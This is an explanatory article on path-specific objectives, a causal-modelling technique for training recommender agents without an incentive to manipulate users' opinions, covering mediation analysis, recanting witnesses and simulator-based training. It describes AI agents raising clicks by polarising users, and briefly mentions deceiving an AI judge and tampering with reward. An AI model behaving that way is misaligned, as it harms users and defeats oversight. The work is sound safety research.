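# Path-specific objectives for preventing agents from manipulating humans

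## Why agents gain from changing the people who judge them

Path-specific objectives are a way of training artificial agents whose success depends on how people react to them. AI safety researchers devised them because an agent rewarded through clicks, ratings or approval can earn more reward by changing the people who provide them. The method comes from research that uses causal graphs to describe agents and their surroundings. Much of that research uses the same example, a recommender system on a social media site.

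A recommender system is a program that picks which posts a user sees. Suppose its operator trains it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. The reward here is the number of clicks over some weeks. The operator hopes the program will learn what each user likes. But posts also change what users think, which affects what they click on later. So the program can increase its reward either by finding posts that suit the user or by turning the user into someone who clicks more. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the second way in a 2019 discussion, quoted in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), when he said that reinforcement learning "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable". For instance, a user in a heightened emotional state may be easier to predict than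 a calm one.

The analysis assumes only that the agent is good enough at its task to find whatever raises its reward, so the agent doesn't need a concept of manipulation. The post-choosing agent is also a simplified case. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) called it a good toy model for thinking about user manipulation, but not a very complete picture of recommenders on the internet. Finding out whether those recommenders do shift people's preferences would take experiments.

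### A causal model of posts and opinions

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, where each arrow means that one variable directly affects another. No chain of arrows leads back to its start. The graph for the recommender has four variables: the user's original opinions, the posts shown, the user's influenced opinions, and clicks. Arrows run from the original opinions and the posts to the influenced opinions, and from the posts and the influenced opinions to clicks.

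A structural causal model turns the graph into equations. Each variable gets a function that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out; the noise terms are independent of one another. Write B for the original opinions, D for the posts, O for the influenced opinions and U for clicks. Then

O = f(B, D, N₁)

U = g(D, O, N₂)

where N₁ and N₂ are noise. All the chance in the model sits in the noise. Once the noise terms, the original opinions and the posts have values, everything else follows.

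An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. The notation do(D = apolitical) means that someone sets the posts to apolitical ones, whatever the user is like. This differs from observing users who happened to see apolitical posts. If the system sends political posts mainly to people who already hold strong views, those who see political posts will be more polarised than the rest even if posts change nobody's mind. Setting the posts from outside removes the link between users' existing views and the posts they see, so any difference that remains is the effect of the posts.

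The equations can also be used to answer a harder kind of question. If a user saw political posts and clicked, would the same user have clicked on those posts with the opinions that apolitical posts would have given them? To find out, we keep the user's noise terms fixed, compute their opinions O as if the posts had been apolitical, and put that value into the equation for clicks while keeping the posts political. This is a nested counterfactual, because one hypothetical value sits inside another. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in ranking such questions above questions about interventions, and notes that experiments alone cannot generally settle them, since nobody can observe the same user under both histories.

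A causal influence diagram adds an agent to the model by marking some nodes as decisions and others as utilities, the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximises. Here the posts are the decision and the clicks are the utility. The decision node has no equation until the agent chooses a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to an action. Arrows into the decision node show what the agent can observe. Once the policy is chosen, the diagram and its equations form an ordinary structural causal model again, so all the questions above make sense for it.

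### The instrumental control incentive

Some invented numbers make the problem concrete. Suppose every user starts out with mild opinions, that apolitical posts leave them mild, and that political posts make them polarised. The chance of a click depends on the posts and on the user's opinions at the time:

| Posts shown | Mild user | Polarised user |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | 4 in 10 | 2 in 10 |
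| Political | 3 in 10 | 6 in 10 |

An agent that shows apolitical posts keeps its users moderate and gets a click rate of 4 in 10, while one that shows political posts polarises them and gets 6 in 10. The agent therefore does best by showing political posts, even though its users liked those posts less at the start.

Part of that success depends on the change in opinion. If the user saw the same political posts but held the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced, the click rate would fall from 6 in 10 to 3 in 10. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions, which means that influencing them is a way to get a higher reward.

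Carey and colleagues, who used the shorter name "control incentive", gave the exact definition for a model with one decision. Let X(d) be the value that a variable X would take if the agent chose d. Let U(X(d)) be the utility when X takes that value but the agent's actual decision still has its effect by every other route. The agent has the incentive over X if, for every optimal policy, there is a context it could find itself in (one with a probability above zero) and an alternative decision d such that

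E[U(X(d)) | context] ≠ E[U | context]

where E is the expected value under that policy. The words "every optimal policy" matter here. If the agent has some equally good policy that does not depend on influencing X, there is no incentive in this sense. The definition also asks for a difference in utility and not specifically for a loss, since an action can help by one route while doing some damage by another.

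The definition of an instrumental control incentive excludes side effects, which are influences that do not serve the agent's objective. If political posts also changed how users voted, but votes did not affect clicks, the agent would have no instrumental control incentive over votes, even though it might change many of them.

An older, broader definition appeared in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019). It built on the "value of control" from decision analysis, which is the most a decision maker should pay a hypothetical wizard for control over an uncertain variable. Carey and colleagues objected that this counts outcomes the agent cannot bring about. A chess program would always gain if its opponent resigned immediately, but knowing this is little help in predicting how it will play when none of its moves can produce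 a resignation. The newer definition is better for predicting behaviour because it considers only the values of X that the agent's decisions could produce.

A diagram is often enough to check for the incentive, without any numbers. Carey and colleagues proved the graphical criterion that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. If there is no such path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility, so replacing X with X(d) does not change the utility. To show that such a path is sufficient, they built a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and every later variable on the path copies the one before it. The optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X is instead set to the value it would have had under decision 0, the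 utility drops to 0.

So a missing path rules out the incentive for any equations that fit the diagram, whereas a path shows only that the incentive is possible. If the two columns of the table above were identical, the path from posts through opinions to clicks would still exist, but opinions would make no difference to clicks and the incentive to change them would vanish. In the recommender's diagram, the criterion allows incentives to change influenced opinions and clicks. The operator wanted only the incentive over clicks. The criterion rules out an incentive to change the original opinions because no arrow runs from the posts back to them.

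The same path exists wherever people supply the reward. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, reduce it to three nodes, where a recommendation affects human preferences and those preferences affect the reward. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for a research group on causal incentives, apply the reasoning to likes on a website and to the ratings that developers use to train language models. They argue that a person has to see what an agent did before judging it, so the agent's behaviour can affect the judge. They expect a stronger effect over long interactions, but the incentive exists even in a single exchange.

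### Delicate and robust state

The usual way to correct an agent that behaves badly is to give it a better reward. For the recommender, this might mean a penalty whenever a user becomes more polarised. Somebody then has to decide which opinions users ought to have and how heavily to penalise each departure from them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call this an "unenviable task". They prefer an agent with no systematic incentive to manipulate preferences over one with an incentive to encourage the right kind.

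Other changes to the reward also have problems. Leaving opinions out of it doesn't help, because an agent rewarded only for clicks still gains from changing opinions that affect clicks. Penalising any change in opinion spares the designer from ranking opinions, but as Ward and colleagues point out, it gives the agent a reason to stop users from developing new interests. A designer could also try to improve the judge, for example with a second AI system that warns people about misleading answers before they rate them. This may well make manipulation harder. But the person's preferences are still on the path from the agent's behaviour to the feedback, so the incentive remains, and the agent now has an incentive to deceive the second system too.

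Farquhar and colleagues instead divide the world into two parts. Delicate state is both subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate influence on it can easily do harm), as with a person's political beliefs. The rest is robust state, which the agent may use as a means to its objective. In the recommender, they treat users' preferences as delicate and users' loyalty to the site as robust, because they see nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service.

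The world at each step has a robust part s and a delicate part z. The current s and z and the agent's action determine, up to chance, the next s and z, and the reward can depend on any of these. Because the two parts affect each other, an agent whose reward depends only on s may still gain by changing z now to get a better s later.

A state can be subtle for five different reasons, according to Farquhar and colleagues:

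- There may be no proper ranking of its values, or it may be wrong to write one down. It may be unethical, for example, for a system to push users systematically towards particular beliefs or political views.
- A ranking may exist, but we may not trust the designers to describe it.
- The designers may know what they want and be unable to enforce it. If the delicate state is the physical implementation of the reward function, an agent that tampers with it may also remove the penalty for tampering.
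- The law may forbid the reward. An agent that deliberately moves the market price of an asset may be committing market manipulation.
- The designers may choose to keep the state out of the reward because of how roles are divided. Judges may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences, and in the same way one agent's performance measure may be something that another agent relies on.

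Users' preferences fall mainly under the first two problems. Better methods of learning what people value could shrink the second, but they do much less for the first, because if no ranking of people's political views is legitimate, learning rankings more accurately does not produce a legitimate one. This seems to be the best reason for looking beyond the reward for preferences, and it would hold even if present methods improved.

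Removing the incentive protects the delicate state only if that state is also stable, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it.

### Predicted clicks under the original opinions

The agent has an incentive to change the user's opinions only if the posts affect those opinions and the changed opinions affect the agent's reward. Carey and colleagues observed that no one can do much about the first condition, because people are affected by what they read. The designer can control the second. They proposed rewarding the agent for predicted clicks instead of actual clicks, with the predictions based on a model of the user's initial opinions.

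In the diagram, the arrow into the agent's utility now comes from the original opinions instead of the influenced ones. An arrow still runs from posts to influenced opinions, but the path ends there, so by the graphical criterion the agent has no instrumental control incentive over those opinions. The new objective scores every post as if the user were still mild. With the numbers in the table, apolitical posts score 4 in 10 and political posts 3 in 10, so the agent switches to apolitical posts. An operator will notice that the agent gives up a third of the clicks it could have had.

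A predictor trained on long user histories will have learnt that many clicks follow political posts, and some of those clicks happened only because earlier posts polarised the user. Using its predictions as the reward would therefore bring back the incentive to change users' opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest instead using a model that treats posts as independent of one another, or one trained on data in which each user saw a single post. They also caution about proxies. If the agent still gains from keeping users agitated, and agitated users drift towards extreme opinions, removing the incentive to change opinions would make little difference.

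Carey later revised the remedy so that the agent is rewarded for the clicks a user would give after seeing inert posts, which don't change preferences, instead of the posts it actually chose. The agent still has an incentive to influence these hypothetical clicks, so it has a reason to find content the user would like. Farquhar and colleagues extended the approach to delicate state in general. They proposed rewarding an agent only for what its actions achieve by routes that bypass the delicate state, as if that state had developed without the agent's influence.

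## Measuring an effect along some causal paths and not others

To score a post as if the user's opinions had developed without it, we have to split the post's effect on clicks into a part that runs through opinions and a part that doesn't. Medical statisticians and social scientists call this mediation analysis, and they call the variable that the effect runs through, here the user's opinions, a mediator. They use it to study, for instance, how much of a drug's benefit comes from its chemistry and how much from patients finding it easy to take. The definitions used in path-specific objectives, and most of the difficulties with them, come from this work.

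### Total, direct and indirect effects

Write R for the reward, a for the action under study and a₀ for a default action. The total effect of a is

E[R(a)] − E[R(a₀)]

where R(a) is the reward that would follow if the agent took a. An experiment can measure this directly. The operator shows item a to a random half of the users and the default item to the rest, and compares their average clicks.

The direct effect of an action is the effect that remains when the mediator, Z, does not respond to the action. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) distinguishes two ways of holding the mediator fixed. His example is a drug that gives people headaches, for which they take aspirin. A researcher can measure the controlled direct effect by giving everyone the same dose of aspirin and comparing patients with and without the drug. The natural direct effect is the effect the drug would have if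 each patient kept to the aspirin they would have taken without it. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero, because they would take no aspirin without the drug, but the controlled direct effect is not zero if the researcher sets a dose of aspirin at which the drug works.

In symbols, the natural effects are

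natural direct effect = E[R(a, Z(a₀))] − E[R(a₀)]

natural indirect effect = E[R(a₀, Z(a))] − E[R(a₀)]

The direct effect is the change in the outcome when the action changes but the mediator stays as it would have been under the default action. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the action stays at the default but the mediator becomes what it would have been under the new action. Both definitions contain a nested counterfactual. Pearl quotes a US court ruling whose test for workplace discrimination is much like the direct effect. The test is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

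The two natural effects don't generally add up to the total effect. In the invented click rates for political and apolitical posts, with apolitical posts as the default, switching to political posts has a total effect of +2 in 10. The direct effect is −1 in 10, because mild users click on 3 in 10 political posts and 4 in 10 apolitical ones. The indirect effect is −2 in 10, because polarised users click on only 2 in 10 apolitical posts. The total is positive even though both of these effects are negative, because the gain comes from showing political posts to polarised users.

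Pearl proved that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change starts from political posts and polarised users, and returns only the opinions to what they were. That lowers the click rate from 6 in 10 to 3 in 10, an effect of −3, so the total effect is −1 − (−3) = +2. The number of clicks that come from changed opinions therefore depends on which posts the user is looking at when the opinions change. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect only in special cases, such as linear models.

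### Approving some arrows and blocking others

Direct and indirect effects are enough when there is one mediator and we only want to know whether an effect passes through it. With several mediators that affect one another, we may want to count one route out of a mediator and ignore another. Pearl's path-specific effect does this by selecting arrows in the graph. A path is approved if every arrow on it is approved. For one user, with fixed noise terms, the calculation goes like this:

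1. Compute the value that every variable would take under the default action.
2. Set the new action and work through the equations again in causal order. Where an approved arrow enters an equation, use the new value of the variable it comes from. Where any other arrow enters, use that variable's default value from the first step.
3. Subtract the outcome under the default from the new outcome.

Averaging the result over the noise gives the effect for the population. The natural direct effect is the special case in which only the arrow from the action to the mediator is blocked.

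Suppose a recommender can show item a or item b. S is 1 if the user finds the article good and 0 otherwise. Z is 1 if the user's taste has hardened, so that they want more and more of the same thing, and 0 otherwise. The chance of a click is

R = 0.2 + 0.3S + 0.4Z

The item affects both article quality (S) and the user's taste (Z), which do not affect each other. The operator thinks it is fair to win clicks through article quality but unfair to win them by hardening the user's taste, so the operator approves the path through S and blocks the arrow from the item to Z.

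| Item | Chance that S = 1 | Chance that Z = 1 | Click rate | Click rate with Z as under the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| a | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| b | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

An agent that maximises clicks picks item a, which wins by 0.70 to 0.55. For the path-specific score, S responds to the item and Z keeps its default chance of 0.2. Item a then scores 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.46, and item b still scores 0.55, so the choice reverses. Relative to the default, item a gains 0.27 in all, of which 0.03 comes from quality and 0.24 from hardened taste. Item b gains 0.12, all of it from quality. (The parts add up here because the equation for R has no term in which S and Z interact.)

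The path-specific score of 0.46 describes a user who saw one item but whose taste developed as if they had seen another. Nobody would ever observe this figure. If the operator showed item a, 70% of users would click instead, so the score has to be calculated from other quantities.

### Estimating the effect of a single action

An operator will not know the equation for R, but may have logs of which items users saw, how their tastes changed and what they clicked on. For a single action followed by a mediator and an outcome, Pearl showed how to get the nested counterfactual from such data:

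E[R(a, Z(a₀))] = Σ_z E[R | a, z] × P(z | a₀)

The mediation formula averages the click rates for item a at each level of taste, weighting each rate by the proportion of users at that level under the default. In the example, 38% of unhardened users and 78% of hardened users click on item a. Under the default, 80% of users are unhardened, so the formula gives 0.8 × 0.38 + 0.2 × 0.78 = 0.46.

Reweighting the logs gives the same number. Of the users who saw item a, 80% hardened, compared with 20% under the default. So, among the users who saw a, we count each hardened user as a quarter of a user and each unhardened user as four, then take the average click rate.

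The formula needs three assumptions. One is positivity, which means that every relevant combination of action and mediator has some chance of occurring. If everybody who saw item a ended up with a hardened taste, the logs would contain no unhardened users of that item to count four times, and we could not estimate how such users respond to it.

Another is that no unmeasured variable confounds the relationships, by affecting both the item and what follows it, or both taste and clicks. Choosing items at random takes care of the item. It does nothing about taste and clicks, because nobody assigned users their tastes. People who spend all evening on the site may harden more and also click more, whatever they see. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, discuss this problem in a randomised trial of job-search workshops. The researchers wanted to know whether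 the workshops reduced depression by helping people find work. Randomising the invitations did not make employed and unemployed participants comparable, so they also had to adjust for how depressed people had been beforehand. With measured background variables C, the formula applies within each group and then averages over the groups:

E[R(a, Z(a₀))] = Σ_c Σ_z E[R | a, z, c] × P(z | a₀, c) × P(c)

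The variables in C must not themselves be effects of the action.

Steen and Vansteelandt show that the effect can still be recovered when C, the common cause of mediator and outcome, is unmeasured, if some measured variable carries the action's whole effect on the mediator and affects the outcome only through the mediator. For example, if items hardened tastes only through the hours spent on one topic, and those hours affected clicks only through taste, the operator could use the hours in place of taste, though few operators could be confident that both conditions hold.

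### An assumption that no experiment can test

The third assumption is independence across counterfactual worlds. Let R(a, z) be whether the user would click if they saw item a and had taste z. Within each group C, R(a, z) must be independent of Z(a₀), the taste the same user would have had after the default item.

These two quantities belong to different histories, so nobody can observe both for the same user, and a larger sample doesn't help. Even an experimenter who could assign tastes as well as items would learn only how often users click for each combination of item and taste, and how often tastes harden under the default, but not whether the users who click are the ones whose tastes harden.

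A structural causal model supplies the missing information by assumption. It takes the noise in taste to be independent of the noise in clicks, which makes R(a, z) and Z(a₀) independent even though a and a₀ are different actions. Steen and Vansteelandt point out that this is a strong assumption. They contrast it with a weaker class of causal models, due to the statistician James Robins, that imposes only restrictions an experiment could in principle check. The mediation formula does not follow in those models.

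How much the assumption matters depends on the equations. In the two-item example, the assumption makes no difference once the equation for R is known, because R is the sum of a quality term and a taste term, and the average of a sum does not depend on how its parts are correlated. The correlation would matter if hardened users cared more about quality than others did.

### The recanting witness

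With more variables in the graph, even independent noise may not be enough. Pearl noticed in 2001 that experiments could not determine some path-specific effects, and he left open the question of which ones. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl answered it in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005). An effect is identifiable if the available data and the causal graph together allow only one value for it. The paper assumes that the investigator has the results of every possible experiment on the variables in the graph.

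They used the example of AZT, a harsh AIDS drug. In their graph, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, for which patients take painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches only lead to painkillers. Suppose we want the effect of AZT on survival with painkillers kept as they would have been without AZT. This effect is identifiable, because blocking AZT's effect through painkillers is the same as blocking the arrow from AZT to headaches. We can treat headaches as if the patient had not taken AZT, and everything else as if they had.

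We can't answer the same question about antibiotics from the data. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. To block only the path through antibiotics, we have to use the value pneumonia would take with AZT on the direct path and the value it would take without AZT on the path through antibiotics. We would need to know how often the same patient would get pneumonia with AZT but not without it.

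A variable in this position is a recanting witness, because it tells one story along one path and a different story along another. By the definition of Avin and colleagues, a variable W, other than the action, is a recanting witness if

- an approved path leads from the action to W,
- an approved path leads from W to the outcome, and
- another path leads from W to the outcome that is not approved.

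They proved that the path-specific effect is not identifiable from experiments if the graph contains such a variable, and is identifiable if the graph contains none and the noise terms are independent. Farquhar and colleagues cite this theorem in their paper on path-specific objectives, but a stray "no" reverses it, so that effects are unidentifiable when there is no such variable. They then apply the criterion correctly.

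Independent noise helps determine the joint distribution of two different variables, because each has its own noise term, but it can't help with one variable under two actions, because W(a) and W(a₀) share a noise term. Their joint distribution depends on how each person would respond to both actions, and experiments measure only how many people respond to each.

The theorem applies to models whose equations can take any form. Avin and colleagues note that in linear models, path-specific effects can be identified even when the graph contains a recanting witness.

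### Why problems with several steps contain a witness

Recanting witnesses appear almost immediately when agents act over several steps. In the general model of Farquhar and colleagues, the robust state after the first step, S₁, affects both the next robust state, S₂, and the next delicate state, Z₂. To keep the agent's influence away from the delicate state, they cut every arrow from actions to delicate states and every arrow from robust to delicate states. The path from the action through S₁ and S₂ to reward is approved, but the path from S₁ through Z₂ to reward is blocked, so S₁ is a recanting witness.

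To see what this does to an actual number, let S₁ be whether a user finishes the first article. If they do, the system finds a better second article (S₂ = 1), and their taste also hardens (Z₂ = 1). If they don't, neither happens. A user who has a better article or a hardened taste always clicks on the second article, and other users click half the time. Now consider two populations, each with three equally common kinds of user:

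| Kind of user | Population 1: default item | Population 1: new item | Population 2: default item | Population 2: new item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Stops | Finishes | Finishes | Finishes |
| Second | Finishes | Stops | Finishes | Stops |
| Third | Finishes | Stops | Stops | Stops |

Avin and colleagues used this pattern in their proof. In both populations, two thirds of users finish the default item and one third finish the new one. The click rate on the second article is also the same in both, 5/6 after the default item and 2/3 after the new one, and no experiment can distinguish the two populations.

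The path-specific score combines the second article the user would see after the new item with the taste they would have after the default. In population 1, every user finishes one item or the other, so everybody clicks and the score is 1. In population 2, the third kind of user finishes neither and clicks half the time, so the score is 5/6. The path-specific effect of the new item is therefore +1/6 in population 1 and zero in population 2.

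The two-item example had no witness only because article quality did not affect taste. If good articles had also hardened tastes, and the operator had blocked the arrow from quality to taste as well, S would have been a witness after a single step.

A designer can avoid the witness by cutting fewer arrows. Avin and colleagues showed that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the action. But if the designer cuts only the arrows from actions to delicate states, the agent can still change S₁ in order to change Z₂, so it still has the incentive that the designer meant to remove. The designer therefore has to choose between an effect that can be identified from data and one that excludes every path through the delicate state.

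### What statisticians do about it

One approach is to consider only effects that are always identifiable. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2018) uses edge interventions, which set a separate value for each arrow leaving a variable. For instance, the treatment might be set to a for its arrow to the outcome and to a₀ for its arrow to the mediator. If all variables are observed and the noise terms are independent, these effects are identifiable by a product formula that generalises the one above.

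Edge interventions may also make it possible to avoid the untestable assumption. Smoking harms people through both nicotine and inhaled smoke, and a nicotine patch delivers only the nicotine. When an action has separable parts like these, an experimenter can change one part, leave the other at its default, and observe the result. For a recommender, this would require a version of item a with the same article quality but the default item's effect on taste, and an operator who could make one would probably just show it to users.

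Another option is to put bounds on the path-specific effect. In the three-kinds example, one third of users stop after the default item and two thirds stop after the new one. The share who would stop after both must therefore be between zero and one third, which puts the path-specific effect between 0 and +1/6. Populations 1 and 2 give the two extremes. Because the range includes no negative values, it shows that the new item does no harm along the approved path, even though its total effect is −1/6. With more steps and variables, there are more unknown joint distributions.

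In 2023, Díaz proposed a slightly different question, which replaces the witness's own value on one of the paths with a random draw from the values that similar people would have, called a recanting twin. The resulting effects are identifiable because a random draw has no hidden connection to the individual, and they equal zero if no effect can pass along the path for anyone.

Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, tested how well twin effects approximate natural ones. The two are equal in a linear model of the outcome where the witness and the later mediator do not interact. They also have the same sign if each path affects everybody in the same direction. For binary outcomes, Le and colleagues derived limits on the difference between the two that can be computed from data. They then simulated 320 settings in which the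 effects were neither linear nor all in one direction. The twin and natural effects differed in which path mattered more in 15% to 56% of cases, depending on the scenario, and in sign in 5% to 43%. The results depended heavily on the correlation between the witness's values under the two treatments, which nobody can observe.

In the three-kinds example, the twin effect and the natural effect can have opposite signs. If the value of S₁ that affects taste is drawn at random from its distribution under the default, independently of the user, the click rate is 8/9 when the second article responds to the new item and 17/18 when it responds to the default. The twin effect is therefore −1/18 in both populations, while the natural effect is +1/6 in population 1 and zero in the other. An agent that used the twin effect would avoid the new item, which would be a mistake in population 1. Le and colleagues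 compared paths, not actions, so their percentages don't measure how often an agent would choose badly, but they are some reason to be cautious about using the twin effect in place of the natural effect.

A different problem arises when the witness is hidden. Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, handle it by using two measured variables as proxies for the witness. They must still assume independence across counterfactual worlds, and they recover only the effect that bypasses the witness, from the treatment to the later mediator to the outcome. This effect is identifiable when the witness is observed, and their advance is to identify it when the witness is hidden. The effect would be of little use to an agent that acts over many steps, because nearly everything its first action achieves later passes through S₁.

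The remaining option is to make stronger assumptions about the equations. Farquhar and colleagues point to simulated environments, where a designer can assume the independence that experiments cannot establish. In a simulator, the noise is a list of random numbers, so a designer can run the same artificial user through both histories and record S₁ each time. This gives an exact answer for the simulated users. Whether it is right for real users depends on whether the simulator has the correct joint behaviour, which data from real users cannot confirm. For example, simulators built on populations 1 and 2 would fit every experiment equally well but give different scores.

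### Choosing treatments by their direct effect

Doctors have reason to choose treatments by a path-specific effect. An HIV drug may be chemically strong but have side effects that lead patients to skip doses. A clinic that can help patients take their medicine may want to know which drug would work best with adherence held at some reference level.

Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018), in *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways*, developed methods for learning such policies and tried them on records of more than 50,000 HIV patients in Nigeria. The theory covers any number of decisions, and the main experiment had two, at the start of treatment and six months later, although Farquhar and colleagues describe the work as limited to a single time step. The aim was to maximise the (log) count of CD4 cells, a measure of immune function, at the end of the first year. The policy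 could use each patient's history, and the calculation held drug toxicity and adherence at reference levels.

One method reweights patients' records in the same way as the two-item example. Each record counts for more if the patient's toxicity and adherence were typical of the reference treatment, and for less if they were typical of the treatment the patient received. The method then finds the best second decision and uses it to evaluate the first.

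With this method, the path-specific policy had an estimated outcome of 7.34, compared with 6.89 for a policy that maximised the total effect and 5.64 for the treatments that patients actually received. A second method gave 6.89 for the path-specific policy and 6.79 for the total-effect policy. The confidence intervals overlap heavily in both cases, and in a simpler analysis with one decision, one method gave the total-effect policy the higher estimate. Nabi and colleagues suggest that path-specific policies may score higher because some of the more effective drugs are harder to take. But the 7.34 estimate applies to patients whose toxicity and adherence stay at the reference levels, so a clinic that adopted the policy and could not keep them there should expect a different outcome.

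Nabi and colleagues avoid a recanting witness by blocking only the arrows that leave the treatments. Adherence in the second half of the year can still depend on the patient's health after the first half, and therefore on the first drug. This is harmless for a doctor, because a drug isn't trying to change how patients behave. But a recommender that learns by reinforcement could learn to use an unblocked path of this kind.

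## Turning a path-specific effect into a training objective

A reinforcement learning agent can use a path that the HIV study left open, in which an action changes the robust state and the robust state later changes the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues close this path by also cutting the arrows from the robust state to later delicate states. These cuts create a recanting witness, so no experiment can identify the effect they want the agent to maximise. They therefore compute it in a model of the world.

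### The decision process and the reduced graph

The method starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each step t, the agent observes the robust state Sₜ, the delicate state Zₜ and its latest reward, then chooses an action Aₜ. The next states and reward depend only on the current states, the action and chance. U is the total reward over all steps.

Instrumental control incentives and path-specific effects are both defined for a single decision, but this process has many. Farquhar and colleagues therefore take the decisions one at a time. When evaluating the action at step t, they assume that all later actions follow a fixed policy π, the one the agent currently expects to follow. Later actions then have equations like any other variable, so Aₜ is the only decision left.

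Starting at step t, the method removes every arrow in the full graph G that runs from an action or a robust state to a later delicate state. We call the remaining graph G′. Cutting the arrows from actions stops a post from changing opinions directly, while cutting those from robust states stops it from doing so indirectly, for example by making users so loyal to the site that they stay for another hour of posts.

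All the arrows out of the delicate state remain in G′. A user's opinions still affect what they click on, how loyal they become and what they think next week, and the agent still observes those opinions. It can tailor its posts to the user, but in G′ the user's opinions develop as if the posts had no effect on them.

### The objective and the proof

The path-specific objective for an action a is

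PSO(a, ε) = SE(a, a₀; U, ε), computed along G′ in the model M(π, a₀)

- a₀ is the default action, with which the objective compares a.
- ε is one complete draw of the noise terms, which settles everything that the model leaves to chance.
- M(π, a₀) is the structural causal model that results when the present action is a₀ and the later ones follow π.
- SE is the path-specific effect on U of switching from a₀ to a, when the change spreads only along the arrows in G′.

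Farquhar and colleagues prove that this reduces to something simpler:

PSO(a, ε) = U(a, Z(a₀), ε) − U(a₀, ε)

Here Z(a₀) is the whole future course of the delicate state under the default action. The last term is the same for every candidate action, so it doesn't affect the choice. The agent should therefore maximise the expected value of U(a, Z(a₀)), the return it would get if it took action a but the delicate state developed as it would under a₀.

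G′ has no arrows from the action or the robust state into the first delicate state after the action, so the path-specific effect computes that delicate state from their default values. It therefore has the value it would have had under a₀. The next delicate state depends on this one and on variables whose arrows are also missing, so it also has its value under a₀, and the same is true of every later delicate state. Given those delicate states, the remaining variables respond to a in the ordinary way, and adding up the rewards gives U(a, Z(a₀)).

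The agent's instrumental control incentive over the delicate state disappears for a similar reason. No path in G′ leads from the action to that state, so the state would be the same whatever the agent did, and the graphical criterion for the incentive is not met. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) observed in *Agent Incentives* that an instrumental control incentive over a variable corresponds to a natural indirect effect of the decision on utility through that variable. This effect is zero in the reduced model.

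This result holds relative to the reduced model, G′. An agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective is an ordinary reward maximiser in G′, so Farquhar and colleagues read its incentives from that model. But the agent acts in the world that G describes, where posts still change opinions and opinions still change clicks. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the agent may systematically influence the delicate state as a side effect of pursuing something else.

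### The training loop

With a simulator, a designer can train the agent like this:

1. Fix the policy π that later actions will follow.
2. From the present state, forecast how the delicate state would develop under the baseline.
3. Simulate the candidate action and the later actions, overwriting the delicate state with the forecast at every step.
4. Add up the rewards along the simulated run.
5. Update the agent towards actions with higher totals, and repeat from the new state.

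If the designer in step 3 let the delicate state follow from the agent's actual behaviour, the procedure would be ordinary reinforcement learning. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) use a shorter version in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. They cut the arrows, give each variable that has lost an arrow a fixed policy or a natural distribution, and train an agent in the altered environment.

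The forecast must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, because that would create a new path from the action through the forecast to the reward. If the designer forecasts next week's opinions partly from how long users stayed on the site after today's post, the forecast may well be more accurate, but the agent also has a reason to choose posts that move the forecast towards opinions that bring more clicks. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by forecasting only from the robust and delicate states before the action.

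The dependence can also enter through the learning algorithm. Many algorithms take one step and then add an estimate of the next state's value, rather than simulating the run to its end. If the algorithm uses the value of the real next state, which includes the altered opinions, the agent gets credit for altering them. The algorithm has to use the value of the state with the forecast opinions instead.

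Farquhar and colleagues add that the imputed values should not depend on the policy being trained. This condition concerns learning, not incentives. The usual proofs that an algorithm will settle on a good policy assume a fixed environment, and a baseline that changed with the policy would keep changing the environment.

The agent may not be able to observe all of the delicate state. In that case it cannot compute the objective, but a designer who knows the simulator's hidden state can compute it during training.

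### What the simulator supplies

A simulator can put the same artificial user through two histories. Doing this with real people would require the kind of trial that Andrews and Didelez (2020) describe in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*. A researcher would observe a person under one treatment, return everything to how it was before, and then observe the same person under the other, which is rarely possible.

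The simulator's answer still depends on how the programmer turned random numbers into events, as Oberst and Sontag (2019) show in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. In their example, one action leads to states 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and another with probabilities of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. The program divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, one per state, each as long as that state's probability. It then draws a number and picks the state whose interval contains it. A draw of 0.3 gives state 2 under the first action. Under the second action, it gives state 3 if the programmer listed the states in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but state 4 if the order was 1, 2, 4, 3. Both programs produce the right probabilities for each action, so no data can show which is correct.

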